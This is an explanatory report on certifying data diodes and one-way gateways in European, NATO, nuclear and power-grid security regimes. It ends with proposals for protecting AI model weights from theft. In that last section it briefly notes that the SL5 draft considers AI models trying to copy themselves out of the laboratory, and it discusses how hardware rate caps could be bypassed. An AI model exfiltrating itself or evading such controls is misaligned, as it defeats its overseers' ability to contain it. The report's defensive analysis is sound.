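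The clearest difference from German practice is that the Dutch publish their assessments, whereas the BSI gives its conditions only to authorized users. *BSPA Assessment of MagiCtwin Diode* (2024), by the AIVD's communications-security agency, NLNCSA, runs to 14 pages and identifies the diode's version, configuration and security functions.

The Fox diode has AIVD approval as well as its EAL7 certificate. According to *Fox Crypto*, a company profile from the Dutch defence industry association NIDV, its manufacturer, Fox, has been a strategic partner of the defence ministry since 2018 to develop and continue supplying custom cryptographic products.

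In December 2025 the Dutch defence and interior ministers issued new security requirements in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2025). The requirements cover staff, buildings, cyber security and cloud services, and include an annex on approved products.

### France's middle tier

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has a step between certifying a product and approving it for classified use. It certifies products under Common Criteria or under CSPN, a shorter national scheme in which a laboratory tests a product for a fixed amount of time. It can then qualify a certified product, which amounts to a government recommendation. For qualification, ANSSI checks that the evaluation covered the functions that matter to users, so a manufacturer has less freedom to choose an easy security target. Use with classified information requires a further decision, called an *agrément*.

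Under this arrangement, a company with valuable secrets but no classified contracts can choose a qualified product whose security claims the state has reviewed, without asking for equipment reserved for state secrets. Qualification doesn't replace the *agrément*, however, and a French official can't treat it as permission to connect a Secret network.

### How a product enters NATO's catalogue

The NATO Information Assurance Product Catalogue is a public list from which alliance bodies and member states can choose security products. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) makes a member state's security authority responsible for vouching for each product. NATO does not test most of them. Diodes and guards are classed as boundary protection, for which NATO requires a specific evaluation and approval by such an authority.

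The authority can base its endorsement on any of three kinds of evidence, which NATO treats as equivalent:

- a Common Criteria certificate against a protection profile that NATO has approved;
- another Common Criteria certificate, with an explanation of how it meets NATO's requirements;
- an approval under the country's own method, with the same kind of explanation.

The sponsoring state must consider the product suitable for its own information as well as NATO's. It submits the security target, the evaluation report and the approved configuration, along with an end date after which NATO archives the product's entry. NATO also expects an update every year.

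Cryptographic products may need NATO approval as well as national approval. BSI states that for NATO SECRET and above, a nationally approved product must pass a second evaluation by NATO and obtain the Military Committee's approval. NATO's directive includes the committee only in the process for cryptographic products, and the catalogue is consistent with the directive. NATO's *Navielektro L2 Data Diode* lists a Finnish diode for use up to NATO SECRET on Finland's approval, whereas NATO's *SDoT Labelling Service* gives a Military Committee reference number for the infodas product.

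The Finnish entry also reflects NATO's enlargement. Finland and Sweden joined after NATO issued its directive in April 2021, so their authorities can now sponsor products. NATO's entry *Advenica Data Diode DD1000A*, updated in October 2025, is based on a Swedish approval up to SECRET.

### What a catalogue entry allows

A system that uses a listed product still needs its own authorization. NATO's directive requires the catalogue to warn that choosing a listed product "does not guarantee an overall secure system/network". The officials responsible for a system must approve the product's configuration, test the installation and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. NATO's catalogue entry for the *Arbit Trust Gateway*, which Denmark approved for NATO SECRET, requires a separate accreditation of every installation. The gateway contains two diodes and restores its approved software at each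 restart, but neither feature shows whether the site has connected it to the wrong network.

The level in an entry is not always a fixed upper limit. Everfox's Data Guard has official approval for NATO RESTRICTED, but NATO does not prohibit its use with information up to NATO SECRET, depending on the operating environment and the risk analysis.

NATO warns that it has a backlog of approved products to add to the catalogue, so a product that is missing may still be approved. A listing doesn't guarantee sales. According to NATO's *Vendor Information*, applicants bear the full cost, and the catalogue's managers can refuse a product even if it meets the minimum criteria.

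### Is the Fox diode approved for Secret or Top Secret?

Sources give different NATO approval levels for the Fox DataDiode. Fox-IT's *Fox DataDiode* advertises a NATO certificate for Top Secret, while *The Fox DataDiode*, a page from the reseller KenBIT, claims only Secret. Security Wizardry's product directory entry, *Fox DataDiode*, also lists Secret, for NATO and for the German and Dutch governments. *Fox DataDiode Ruggedised 1G-10G*, a page from the reseller Becolve, claims Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest level, but calls this status provisional.

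According to NATO's catalogue entry *Sentyron DataDiode EAL7+ 1/10 Gbps (FDDV3)*, last updated on 4 September 2025, the AIVD has certified the data diode "up to and including Cosmic Top Secret". The entry lists the product under the name of Fox's successor company and mentions no provisional status.

The field for a Military Committee reference contains a Dutch number, in the same format as the one on the AIVD's advice for the MagiCtwin diode, so the Top Secret approval appears to be Dutch. Fox-IT's phrase "NATO certificate" is misleading if it suggests that NATO did a separate evaluation. The claims of Secret approval may be out of date or refer to older models. For example, Security Wizardry describes a 1-gigabit device, but the current range also includes a 10-gigabit model.

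### Why states want to control the supplier

A dishonest manufacturer could build a diode that passes every ordinary test and still leaks, for example by hiding a second light source on the receiving side that stays dark until a particular signal arrives. An authority that can inspect the drawings, the factory and the staff is more likely to discover this than one that imports finished boxes. It can also check later batches and prosecute people who deceive it. Similar deception has happened with cipher machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss manufacturer Crypto AG and read the messages of governments that had bought its weakened products.

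Governments also want to be able to get repairs and spare parts in a crisis. The it-sa 365 trade-fair listing *SDoT Cross Domain Solutions* advertises the infodas products as German-made and "ITAR free", meaning that US arms export controls don't apply to them. A buyer therefore doesn't need US permission to pass the equipment to an ally.

NATO is strictest about the origin of cryptographic products, which it lists only if they were developed and produced in a member state. It accepts other security products from outside the alliance if a member sponsors them. The distinction is reasonable because a flaw in a cipher can be almost impossible to find by testing, whereas an inspector can trace a diode's light path.

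Domestic origin alone, however, is weak evidence of security. The BSI's *Fragenkatalog, hier* (2019), a statement to a parliamentary committee, acknowledges that Germany and Europe depend heavily on the United States for software and on China for hardware. A guard assembled in Cologne may contain a foreign processor that no German inspector can fully examine. A small national market also supports few suppliers. Many agencies may therefore use the same product and be exposed to the same undiscovered flaw.

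National control also leads to repeated evaluations. The BSI, SECAN, a second EU country's agency and commercial laboratories have all evaluated products in the SDoT family. The EU builds this repetition into its procedure for cryptographic products. Council of the EU (2025) lists two national evaluators for each of several products, and Germany and the Netherlands check each other's work. The Dutch were the second evaluators of SINA Workstation H version 2.8, a German encryption product. The Council approved it in October 2017 and ended the approval on 31 December 2025, so work on a successor was needed even though the product had passed both evaluations.

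The second evaluation has some value, because another team may notice what the first one missed or was under pressure to overlook. But authorities don't publish how often this happens, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit justifies a two-year delay. A full second examination may well be worth the wait for a complex guard, but if the product is a diode with no software, a second authority could learn most of what it needs by reviewing the first authority's evidence and opening a few units. NATO's directive already calls for evaluators to reuse as much evidence as possible, but they can do this only if the first authority shares reports it treats as secret.

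## Nuclear plants and electric utilities: one-way links required or rewarded by regulators

A US nuclear plant can install a data diode without any authority approving that model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plant's plan for protecting its computers, and NRC inspectors later check whether the plant follows it. The North American power grid has no list of approved diodes either. Grid standards exempt a site from certain requirements if nobody outside can reach its control systems over a two-way network connection, and a one-way gateway can meet that condition.

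Power stations mostly use diodes as the factory in the Fox example does, with the control network on the sending side. This lets readings leave and keeps commands from coming in, but it doesn't limit what data can leave.

### The rule, the guide and the template

The binding rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from March 2009 and appears in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. It requires a plant to provide "high assurance" that it has adequately protected the computers and networks behind its safety, security and emergency functions. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because the Commission treats it as equivalent to reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The plant must prepare for attacks up to the design basis threat, the strongest attacker the NRC requires plants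 to defend against. The NRC keeps some of that attacker's characteristics secret.

The rule requires layered defences and the ability to detect attacks, respond to them and recover. It leaves the choice of equipment to the plant and mentions no diodes, firewalls or other devices. Existing plants had until 23 November 2009 to submit their plans for approval.

The NRC's guide to the rule, RG 5.71, describes one approach that its staff accept. Gavrilas told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the staff had published the current version on 3 February 2023. The official notice, NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), followed ten days later. The Nuclear Energy Institute publishes the industry's own template, NEI 08-09. Revision 5, NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, came out in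 January 2010 and Revision 6 that April. The NRC accepts both RG 5.71 and NEI 08-09 as models for a plant's cyber security plan.

In October 2010 the Commission decided that the rule also covered plant equipment outside the reactor that could affect radiological safety. That equipment had previously come under the federal energy regulator's cyber rules. The industry institute petitioned for a narrower scope in June 2014, and the agency published its refusal seven years later (NRC, 2021).

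### Five levels and two one-way boundaries

NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the draft of Revision 1 that the agency issued for public comment, describes an acceptable network with five levels. They correspond roughly to the physical security areas of a plant:

| Level | Physical area | Link to the next level out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area | One-way, outwards only |
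| 3 | Protected area | One-way, outwards only |
| 2 | Area the owner controls | Monitored and restricted |
| 1 | Corporate area | Monitored and restricted |
| 0 | Public area | None |

Level 4 holds the systems for safety and security, along with any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm them. For example, an engineer in the company's offices may want to monitor a coolant temperature. A server at Level 4 sends the reading through a diode to Level 3, and a second diode passes it to a server at Level 2. The engineer's computer reads a copy from that server through a firewall. An intruder who takes over the Level 2 server can falsify what the engineer sees, but has no network path back to the coolant system.

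Because of the diodes, software updates can't reach a Level 4 system over the network, so staff have to bring them in another way, such as on a portable drive. Under the draft, the plant should use several different security measures to ensure that an update contains no known malware and that nobody altered it on the way.

How firmly the NRC requires one-way flow depends on the document:

- The rule doesn't require it.
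- The draft guide allows "only one-way data flow" across the two inner boundaries. It calls hardware, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the other, the "preferred" way to enforce this.
- The guide as a whole is optional, and a plant may use another method if it can justify it.
- The plant's approved plan is what inspectors enforce. A plant that has written the two one-way boundaries into its plan has to maintain them.

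Under the draft, a plant should also block communications that start at a lower level and go to a critical system at a higher one, unless the plant supports an exception with a full justification and a risk analysis. A diode can't allow exceptions, so this provision makes sense only for a boundary that uses something else.

According to the NRC's draft, a diode alone would not satisfy the rule's requirement for layered defences, because an attacker could get around it through the supply chain, portable media, a wireless link or physical access. The plant also needs other controls to detect a change to a critical system and undo it before it causes harm.

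### What inspectors check

NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) has applied since 1 January 2026. Every three years, two regional inspectors and a specialist spend a week at the plant, with about 70 hours of inspection in total. They choose three critical systems, normally one each from the safety, important-to-safety, and security categories. The procedure lists "one-way deterministic data devices" among the items inspectors should consider when choosing what to examine, so they may not examine a particular diode on a given visit. The NRC has also told inspectors to keep to the minimum number of samples if more would add nothing to their assessment.

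The inspectors check the physical and logical boundaries between levels, how the plant controls portable media, and whether it assessed each change to a critical system before making it. The procedure doesn't call for a laboratory test of a diode's optics or circuit board.

The plant itself does most of the detailed checking. Under the draft guide, its staff should start at each critical device and trace every cable to its end, examining any firewalls and diodes along the way. If they can't follow a cable by eye, they can use an electrical test. They must resolve any connection that doesn't appear in the records. This inspection addresses the risk of another connection between the two networks, a risk that the Fox diode's certificate leaves to the site.

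Plants can shorten the planned NRC inspection to about 45 hours by running attacks against a virtual copy of their network while the NRC observes. The copy has to match the plant's real configuration reasonably well. But a simulated diode blocks return traffic because it is programmed to, so the test would not reveal a faulty or wrongly connected physical device.

### What a plant has to keep on file

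Under 10 CFR 73.54, a plant keeps its analyses and supporting technical information about a diode rather than sending them to the NRC, but inspectors can ask to see them. The plant must retain these records until the NRC terminates its licence, which can take decades, and keep superseded portions of them for at least three years after replacing them.

The rule doesn't specify a Common Criteria certificate or any other test report. The draft guide calls for a record of the requirements for each critical device's development and evaluation, and of what its vendor must do to preserve its integrity. Inspectors also check that every contract and request for proposals includes security requirements. They can follow a purchased device from its development and testing through shipping and storage to installation. A diode's EAL7 certificate would be useful evidence, but the plant's own tests might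 be too.

This arrangement avoids much of the waiting that affects cross-domain products. If a one-way gateway's software needs a fix, the plant assesses the new version, checks that the flaw is gone and installs it, without sending the product back to a laboratory. The drawback is that the organization that wants the change also judges its safety. An inspector may not review that decision for up to three years, or may never review it.

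The scheme was slow to start. The NRC first inspected interim measures, then the fixes for the problems it had found. It began checking whether plants had carried out their plans in full only in 2017, eight years after the rule.

### The 2026 proposals

On 23 June 2026 the NRC released *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), a package that includes a proposed Revision 2 of RG 5.71 and accompanies a proposed rule to modernize the security requirements for nuclear plants. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* describes a shift from prescriptive requirements to criteria based on performance and risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), published the same day as the draft guides, argued that the proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection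 against terrorist attacks to save money.

The effect on diodes may be small, since 10 CFR 73.54 already lets the plant choose the device. The guide and the approved plans matter more than the regulation. Revision 2 of the guide will determine whether the NRC still recommends one-way flow at the two inner boundaries.

New types of reactor already have an alternative. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* sets out 10 CFR 73.110, which plants licensed under the NRC's newer framework can choose. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), another draft guide from June, would extend its advice on that option to plants licensed under the older frameworks. Under this option, the operator analyses which attacks could cause an accident or help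 an intruder, then sets the protection to match. The operator of a small reactor might therefore justify fewer barriers than the five-level design requires if a cyber attack couldn't cause a serious accident there.

### The power grid's test of connectivity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. *The U.S. NRC Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a report for the NRC by Shinn and Simonds, compares these standards with RG 5.71. The nuclear guide recommends one-way flow, while the CIP standards neither require nor recommend it but reduce an operator's duties if it removes two-way access.

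NERC sorts the control systems of the grid into high, medium and low impact, according to how much damage their loss or misuse could do. Many requirements apply to medium-impact systems only if they have "external routable connectivity". A system has this connectivity if a device outside its electronic security perimeter (the logical border around its network) can access it over a two-way connection that uses a routable protocol, such as the internet protocol.

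A one-way gateway that sends data outwards doesn't provide external routable connectivity. If a site has no two-way routable connection, its medium-impact systems are exempt from every requirement that depends on such connectivity. High-impact systems, which are mostly in large control centres, get much less relief, because most requirements apply to them however they connect.

Under the definition, an old serial line can qualify for the same relief as a diode, even if commands travel over it in both directions, because it carries data between two fixed points without a routable protocol.

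CIP-005-7, the standard on electronic perimeters, took effect in October 2022. NERC has written replacements for it and several related standards to accommodate virtual machines, and FERC proposed in September 2025 to approve them. NERC asked for a two-year transition after approval, so CIP-005-7 should still apply in October 2026. CIP-003-9 took effect in April 2026. It requires low-impact sites to have electronic controls on routable connections to the outside, and NERC has long listed one-way gateways as an example of such controls.

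### One power plant, with and without a gateway

Suppose a gas-fired plant can generate 1,600 megawatts, and one control system could shut down all its units within minutes. NERC's threshold for such a system is 1,500 megawatts, so this one counts as medium impact. Engineers at head office want the plant's performance data. In the first design, they connect to the plant through a firewall that allows traffic both ways. In the second, a one-way gateway copies the data to a server at head office. The plant has no other outside network connection, and the grid operator gives instructions by telephone.

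| Duty | Firewall | One-way gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Put networked control systems inside a defined perimeter (CIP-005) | Yes | Yes |
| Send remote users through an intermediate system with encryption and multi-factor authentication (CIP-005) | Yes | No |
| Run background checks and security training for people with access, and withdraw access promptly when they leave (CIP-004) | Yes | No |
| Control, monitor and log entry to the equipment, and escort visitors (CIP-006) | Yes | No, but procedures must restrict physical access |
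| Disable network ports the system doesn't need (CIP-007) | Yes | No |
| Generate alerts for security events (CIP-007) | Yes | No |
| Assess patches, protect against malware and log security events (CIP-007) | Yes | Yes |
| Record the system's configuration and control changes (CIP-010) | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for incidents and recovery (CIP-008 and CIP-009) | Yes | Yes |

The incentive will grow under CIP-015-1, which FERC approved in June 2025. The standard will require monitoring for intruders inside the perimeter, but among medium-impact systems it applies only to those with external routable connectivity. Plants like this one have until October 2030 to comply. The plant with the gateway would not need to buy the monitoring equipment.

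This choice is voluntary and has drawbacks. The control system's manufacturer can no longer fix faults remotely and has to send somebody. If a contractor installs a two-way link, even for a week, the avoided duties return, so the owner has to be able to show auditors that no such link exists.

A substation would be harder to protect with a gateway that only sends data outwards. Most substations have no staff, so the control centre has to send commands to open and close circuit breakers, and the gateway would block them. The utility could use a serial line for the commands and the gateway for everything else, but an attacker who had taken over the control centre could then get in through the serial line.

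Some of the relief is hard to justify on security grounds. An attacker abroad can't reach the plant through the gateway, so dropping the rules on remote access is reasonable. Background checks and monitored doors, however, protect against people on the site, whom the gateway doesn't stop. The best argument for the exemption is that an insider can usually attack only one plant, while an attacker with remote access might reach many at once. But the NRC lists physical access and portable media among the ways around a diode, and the CIP standards impose fewer duties on a diode's owner concerning the people who could use those routes.

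### The January 2026 guidance on industrial connectivity

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026, sets out eight principles for connecting the computers and networks that control physical processes. The UK's NCSC wrote it with partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States (CISA and the FBI). The principles are goals, not minimum requirements, so operators don't have to buy anything.

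The agencies advise operators to use outbound-only, one-way traffic where possible. The simplest form is UDP with network rules that block inbound traffic. For high-threat environments, they suggest considering hardware such as a diode, which prevents a misconfigured device from restoring two-way communication.

The agencies distinguish a diode from a cross-domain solution. If untrusted data come in through a diode and ordinary software on the trusted side then sanitizes them, the agencies don't consider the arrangement cross-domain, because a malformed file could exploit a flaw in that software. At a minimum, they expect hardware to verify the structure of the data first.

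The guidance also warns against installing one diode in each direction and letting software on the trusted side process whatever arrives and manage the exchange. Together, the diodes restore a two-way connection whose security depends on that software. An attacker can send a malicious request through one diode, take over the software, and receive stolen data or the result of a command through the other. The high-end designs described earlier also use a diode in each direction, but they put independent filters in both paths.

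One-way hardware can also let a utility keep monitoring a plant during an attack. If the utility learns that its office network is compromised, it can cut every ordinary connection to the plant but leave the diode that sends out readings, so staff elsewhere can still see whether the plant is running normally. The agencies recommend extra checks that the readings are within the expected range.

In their guidance, the NCSC and its partners say that regulators who prescribe network designs should update them routinely, retire old ones and move all users to the new ones. The NRC falls short on routine updates, as it issued the first version of RG 5.71 in 2009 and the second in 2023. Operators who find their regulator's design too weak should add their own controls, such as one-way hardware.

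### How many plants use one-way hardware

Neither the NRC nor NERC appears to publish a count of installed diodes. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* states that US plants isolate their critical safety and security systems with either air gaps, meaning no network connection, or hardware isolation devices. This suggests that one-way hardware is common, but NEI is the industry's own association, and its statement doesn't show how many plants chose each option.

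Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways to nuclear plants, advertises "absolute protection" against attacks from less trusted outside networks and a network design that complies with "NRC 5.71". RG 5.71 is guidance on a plant's whole security programme, so a gateway can help a plant follow it but can't make the plant compliant by itself. The NRC doesn't certify products against the guide.

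### Does it matter which diode?

The CIP rules may reward poor one-way links, because the definition refers to the connection, not to hardware, and sets no standard for the device. An owner might argue that a firewall rule blocking incoming traffic is enough, although an administrator could reverse that rule in seconds. In New Zealand's government networks, by contrast, GCSB ties the assurance level of a diode to the classification of the network, so the most sensitive networks get the most thoroughly evaluated devices.

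Defenders of regulation by design can reply that the main claim about a diode is simple enough for a competent engineer to check on site. The engineer can look for a second fibre, try to send data backwards, and use a light meter to confirm that the receiving side emits no light. No comparable check exists for a guard's filters.

However, a diode's construction can make this harder. sec-certs holds the security target for OPSWAT's NetWall diode, which uses ordinary fibre-optic network cards with modified transceivers. A transceiver normally both sends and receives light, but here one can only send and the other can only receive. An inspector may not be able to tell a modified transceiver from a standard one by sight, and a technician might replace a failed one with the wrong part. The light meter would reveal the mistake only if somebody used it after the repair.

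According to the same sec-certs records, the evaluated part of the product is software that runs on Linux-based machines on each side of the optical link. A flaw in that software could stop or falsify the plant's readings, but it would not by itself let an outsider into the control network, provided the transceivers work as described.

For a plant that only sends data outwards, the defenders have the stronger argument. The most subtle leaks, such as the signal through the power supply that concerned the evaluators of the Fox diode, are of little use to an outsider unless malicious software is already running inside the plant to receive them. An expensive certificate would therefore add less security than a careful search for other cables. The argument is weaker if a diode brings data into the protected network, because the quality of the software that reads those data then matters a great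 deal.

All of this depends on having enough qualified inspectors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff faster than normal and that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior and experienced people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them.

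## What AI security proposals ask of outbound-link hardware

A power plant's diode lets any amount of data leave, because its owner is mainly worried about commands coming in. An AI laboratory worries instead about data going out, because anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights (the learned numbers that hold its capabilities) has the model without paying to train it. A thief who steals the weights over a network has to send them through an outbound link, so several recent proposals call for special hardware there.

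The size of the weights makes this problem different from the air base's. The Secret paragraph in the planner's report is short enough to hide in a photograph, so a guard has to examine content. A large model's weights can take up a terabyte, which would need about three months to cross a link limited to one megabit per second. A device could therefore obstruct the theft by limiting the link's speed, without examining the content.

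### The SL5 standard and its weight enclaves

In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the most capable states. The most detailed public requirements for it come from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group published a preliminary version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). It updated the web edition on 4 June, but that edition is still version 0.1 (SL5 Task Force, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026).

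The draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and they can use access that a state has built up over decades. They may recruit employees or tamper with hardware before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues also consider AI models that try to copy themselves out of the laboratory, but they leave specific measures against this to later versions.

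Like the US overlay for cross-domain solutions, the draft adapts NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. The draft's 43 controls cover buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare, because the group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, a laboratory keeps its most sensitive work on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to any outside network. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller zones for a model's weights and the systems that must read them to train, run or study the model. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave. Researchers work in the wider SL5 Network, where models can also run experiments in confined environments.

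The bandwidth limiter belongs on the enclave's boundary, inside the closed SL5 Network, so a thief would have to get the weights through the limiter and then out of the network. This arrangement doesn't suit a model served to the public over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research, which would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them.

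### A hard cap on outbound data

The relevant control is SC-7(10), which NIST calls "Prevent Exfiltration". Thiergart and colleagues add that laboratories should physically limit the flow of data out of each enclave with hardware that enforces a fixed maximum rate. They also recommend monitoring traffic, tracking bandwidth use and searching for hidden data. If an attacker evades all three, the rate cap still limits how much data can leave in a day.

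The control rests on a stated assumption, that the weights are "substantially larger" than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the laboratory needs other controls. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep outputs small:

- move systems that need large volumes of data into the enclave;
- remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out;
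- combine results, or extract only the necessary information;
- send out a high-level plan for an experiment and let a less capable model outside carry it out.

The assumption is easiest to satisfy for a large model that writes text, and would be harder to satisfy for a small model that produces hours of video. A laboratory with copies of the same weights in several enclaves would also have to consider the enclaves' caps together, since a thief could take a different part of the weights from each.

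A cap does not protect small secrets. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, but a description of a new training method may fit on a single page, which any usable link can carry. A cap also does not prevent someone from collecting a model's answers and training an imitation on them. For these threats, the draft relies on isolation of the wider network, staff vetting and monitoring.

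The draft also permits transfers that bypass the limiter. Any transfer too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, so a full copy of the weights may leave the enclave on a drive. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of employees. The limiter can't prevent theft by this route if both approvers are corrupt, or if someone has stolen the encryption keys.

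Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a maximum rate. Each laboratory is supposed to choose one, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, that would make copying the weights take unacceptably long. They list the threshold as an unresolved question, and it is still listed in the web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*. Until this is settled, two laboratories could follow the control with very different caps.

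### Which components need a certificate

The draft refers to many government standards, but most of them are specifications for building or measuring something. Only one kind of device must have a certificate for its type:

| Component | What it must meet | How the laboratory gets evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encryptors on links between sites | FIPS 140-3, Level 3 or higher; two from different suppliers in series | Certificate from a government validation programme |
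| Racks for systems that process the most sensitive models | NSA specification 94-106 or equivalent, which reduces radio signals by 100 decibels | Measurement; no certificate specified |
| Cables that carry enclave traffic outside the hardened area | CNSSI 7003, a US government standard for protected cabling | Construction to the standard |
| Buildings | Applicable parts of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence | Accreditation by the laboratory's own chief security officer or site security manager |
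| AI accelerators, the chips that run the models | A list of security features, such as refusing unsigned firmware | Tests on a sample before acceptance |
| Bandwidth limiter | A maximum outbound rate, enforced in hardware | Exfiltration tests, as often as the laboratory decides |

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. Its certificates don't cover how fast a link can carry data, so a validated encryptor would transmit stolen model weights like any other data. Thiergart and colleagues also question whether Level 3 is enough for encryptors against such a strong attacker. NSA Type 1 products meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

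The draft names no certificate, evaluation level or independent laboratory for the limiter. The only specific evidence it mentions is the exfiltration test, which comes from NIST's original control. In such a test, staff might send data out of the enclave as fast as they can and measure how much arrives. This would show that the cap works under ordinary conditions, but it probably wouldn't reveal a hidden function that lifts the cap when a particular signal arrives.

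The draft's general hardware rules could help with that. They call for the laboratory to inspect critical components before use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. An inspector might find an extra chip on the limiter's circuit board, but a weakness in the original design would be harder to find because every unit would look the same.

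Under the draft, the laboratory also approves its own buildings. The company's security chief accredits them, whereas in government an official from outside the company would accredit a room for sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that self-certification may not provide meaningful assurance. A laboratory that follows the draft has no regulator to inspect its work, unlike a US nuclear plant.

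### RAND's data centres for finished models

On 4 August 2026, RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a strategy for protecting a model after training. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The design combines strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols for communication between partitions, which RAND calls realms. It aims to keep the weights, the algorithms and the users' data confidential and unaltered.

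A single diode isn't enough, because questions have to reach the model and answers have to leave the data centre. The NCSC and its partners warned that two opposing diodes are only as secure as the software between them. Formal verification of that software addresses the weakness, provided it proves the right property. An outbound diode also doesn't limit the data rate, so the protocol or another device has to stop the model's weights from leaving in place of answers.

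Under RAND's method, which runs from "concept to circuit", designers include only the features the data centre needs and use formal methods for the components that require high assurance. If the proofs extend to the circuits, they would cover more than the Fox diode's EAL7 evaluation, which required no proof about the circuit board. As with seL4, they would still depend on assumptions about the physical hardware.

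RAND's summary of the strategy cites formal methods as the source of assurance and mentions no product certificate or outside evaluator. The approach therefore needs people who can judge whether a proof covers the relevant threats. A laboratory could hire them, but a buyer or government agency would want to know how independent they were.

RAND states that organizations can build such data centres today with proven technologies. The SL5 Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029 and finds current AI accelerators inadequate. Much of the difference probably comes from what each facility has to do. RAND's data centre runs fixed software, has limited connectivity and restricts physical access. The SL5 draft also has to accommodate training and research, where code changes constantly.

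RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the constraints rule out many other uses. The design relies on "proven technologies", but RAND asks interested organizations to start detailed design and prototyping, so evaluators don't yet have a complete system to test.

### Why existing standards fit training clusters poorly

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains advanced models. The standards include SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The paper assumes that one company owns and uses the whole site, and it considers attacks by states and sophisticated insiders.

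Most of these standards are written for networks where defenders can inspect traffic at the outer edge and at internal borders. In a training cluster, however, most traffic moves between accelerators, over fast internal networks that have no points where a security device could inspect or block it. Monitoring tools designed for offices also may not handle the volume.

One argument for capping outbound data at the edge of the cluster is that the limiter doesn't have to inspect internal traffic. But much would depend on the cap, because an intruder might collect the weights inside the cluster without passing an inspection point. The limiter would then be the first device in the intruder's way.

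During training, a cluster regularly saves checkpoints so that it can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't protect it sufficiently. Sending checkpoints to a backup site over a network would require a link fast enough to carry the whole model. Under the SL5 draft, a laboratory would have to use encrypted drives instead.

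The foundation advises laboratories to build on existing standards by starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and writing an overlay for AI. Thiergart and colleagues did essentially this a month later. Without a common standard, laboratories either treat a training cluster as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls, which outsiders cannot assess consistently.

### One sentence in NIST's draft

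The closest official document is *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), an initial draft of NIST Special Publication 800-239. Guo works in NIST's computer security division and Tomlinson in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They attribute the need for standards to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

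Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into zones for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside and contains an AI gateway, which receives users' requests and returns the model's answers, and a data transfer node, which moves large datasets in and out at high speed. They write that for some high-security sites, ingress and egress gateways "can be rate-limited".

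This is much weaker than the SL5 control. "Can" makes the limit optional, and the draft doesn't specify a rate, a test or whether hardware has to enforce the limit. An ordinary gateway could satisfy the sentence with a software setting, which an intruder who took over the gateway could change. The draft also lists rate limiting among the AI gateway's functions, but there the term usually means restricting how many requests a customer may send. This helps against someone querying the model to build an imitation, but does little against a thief copying the weights through another connection.

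The draft and the SL5 standard also differ on training across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model across them, and warn that attackers could target such links. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit direct network connections between weight enclaves and concede that this might make distributed training infeasible. Their one speculative alternative is to exchange training updates once a day on physical media. A developer that relies on fast links between sites would therefore have to redesign its training to follow the SL5 draft.

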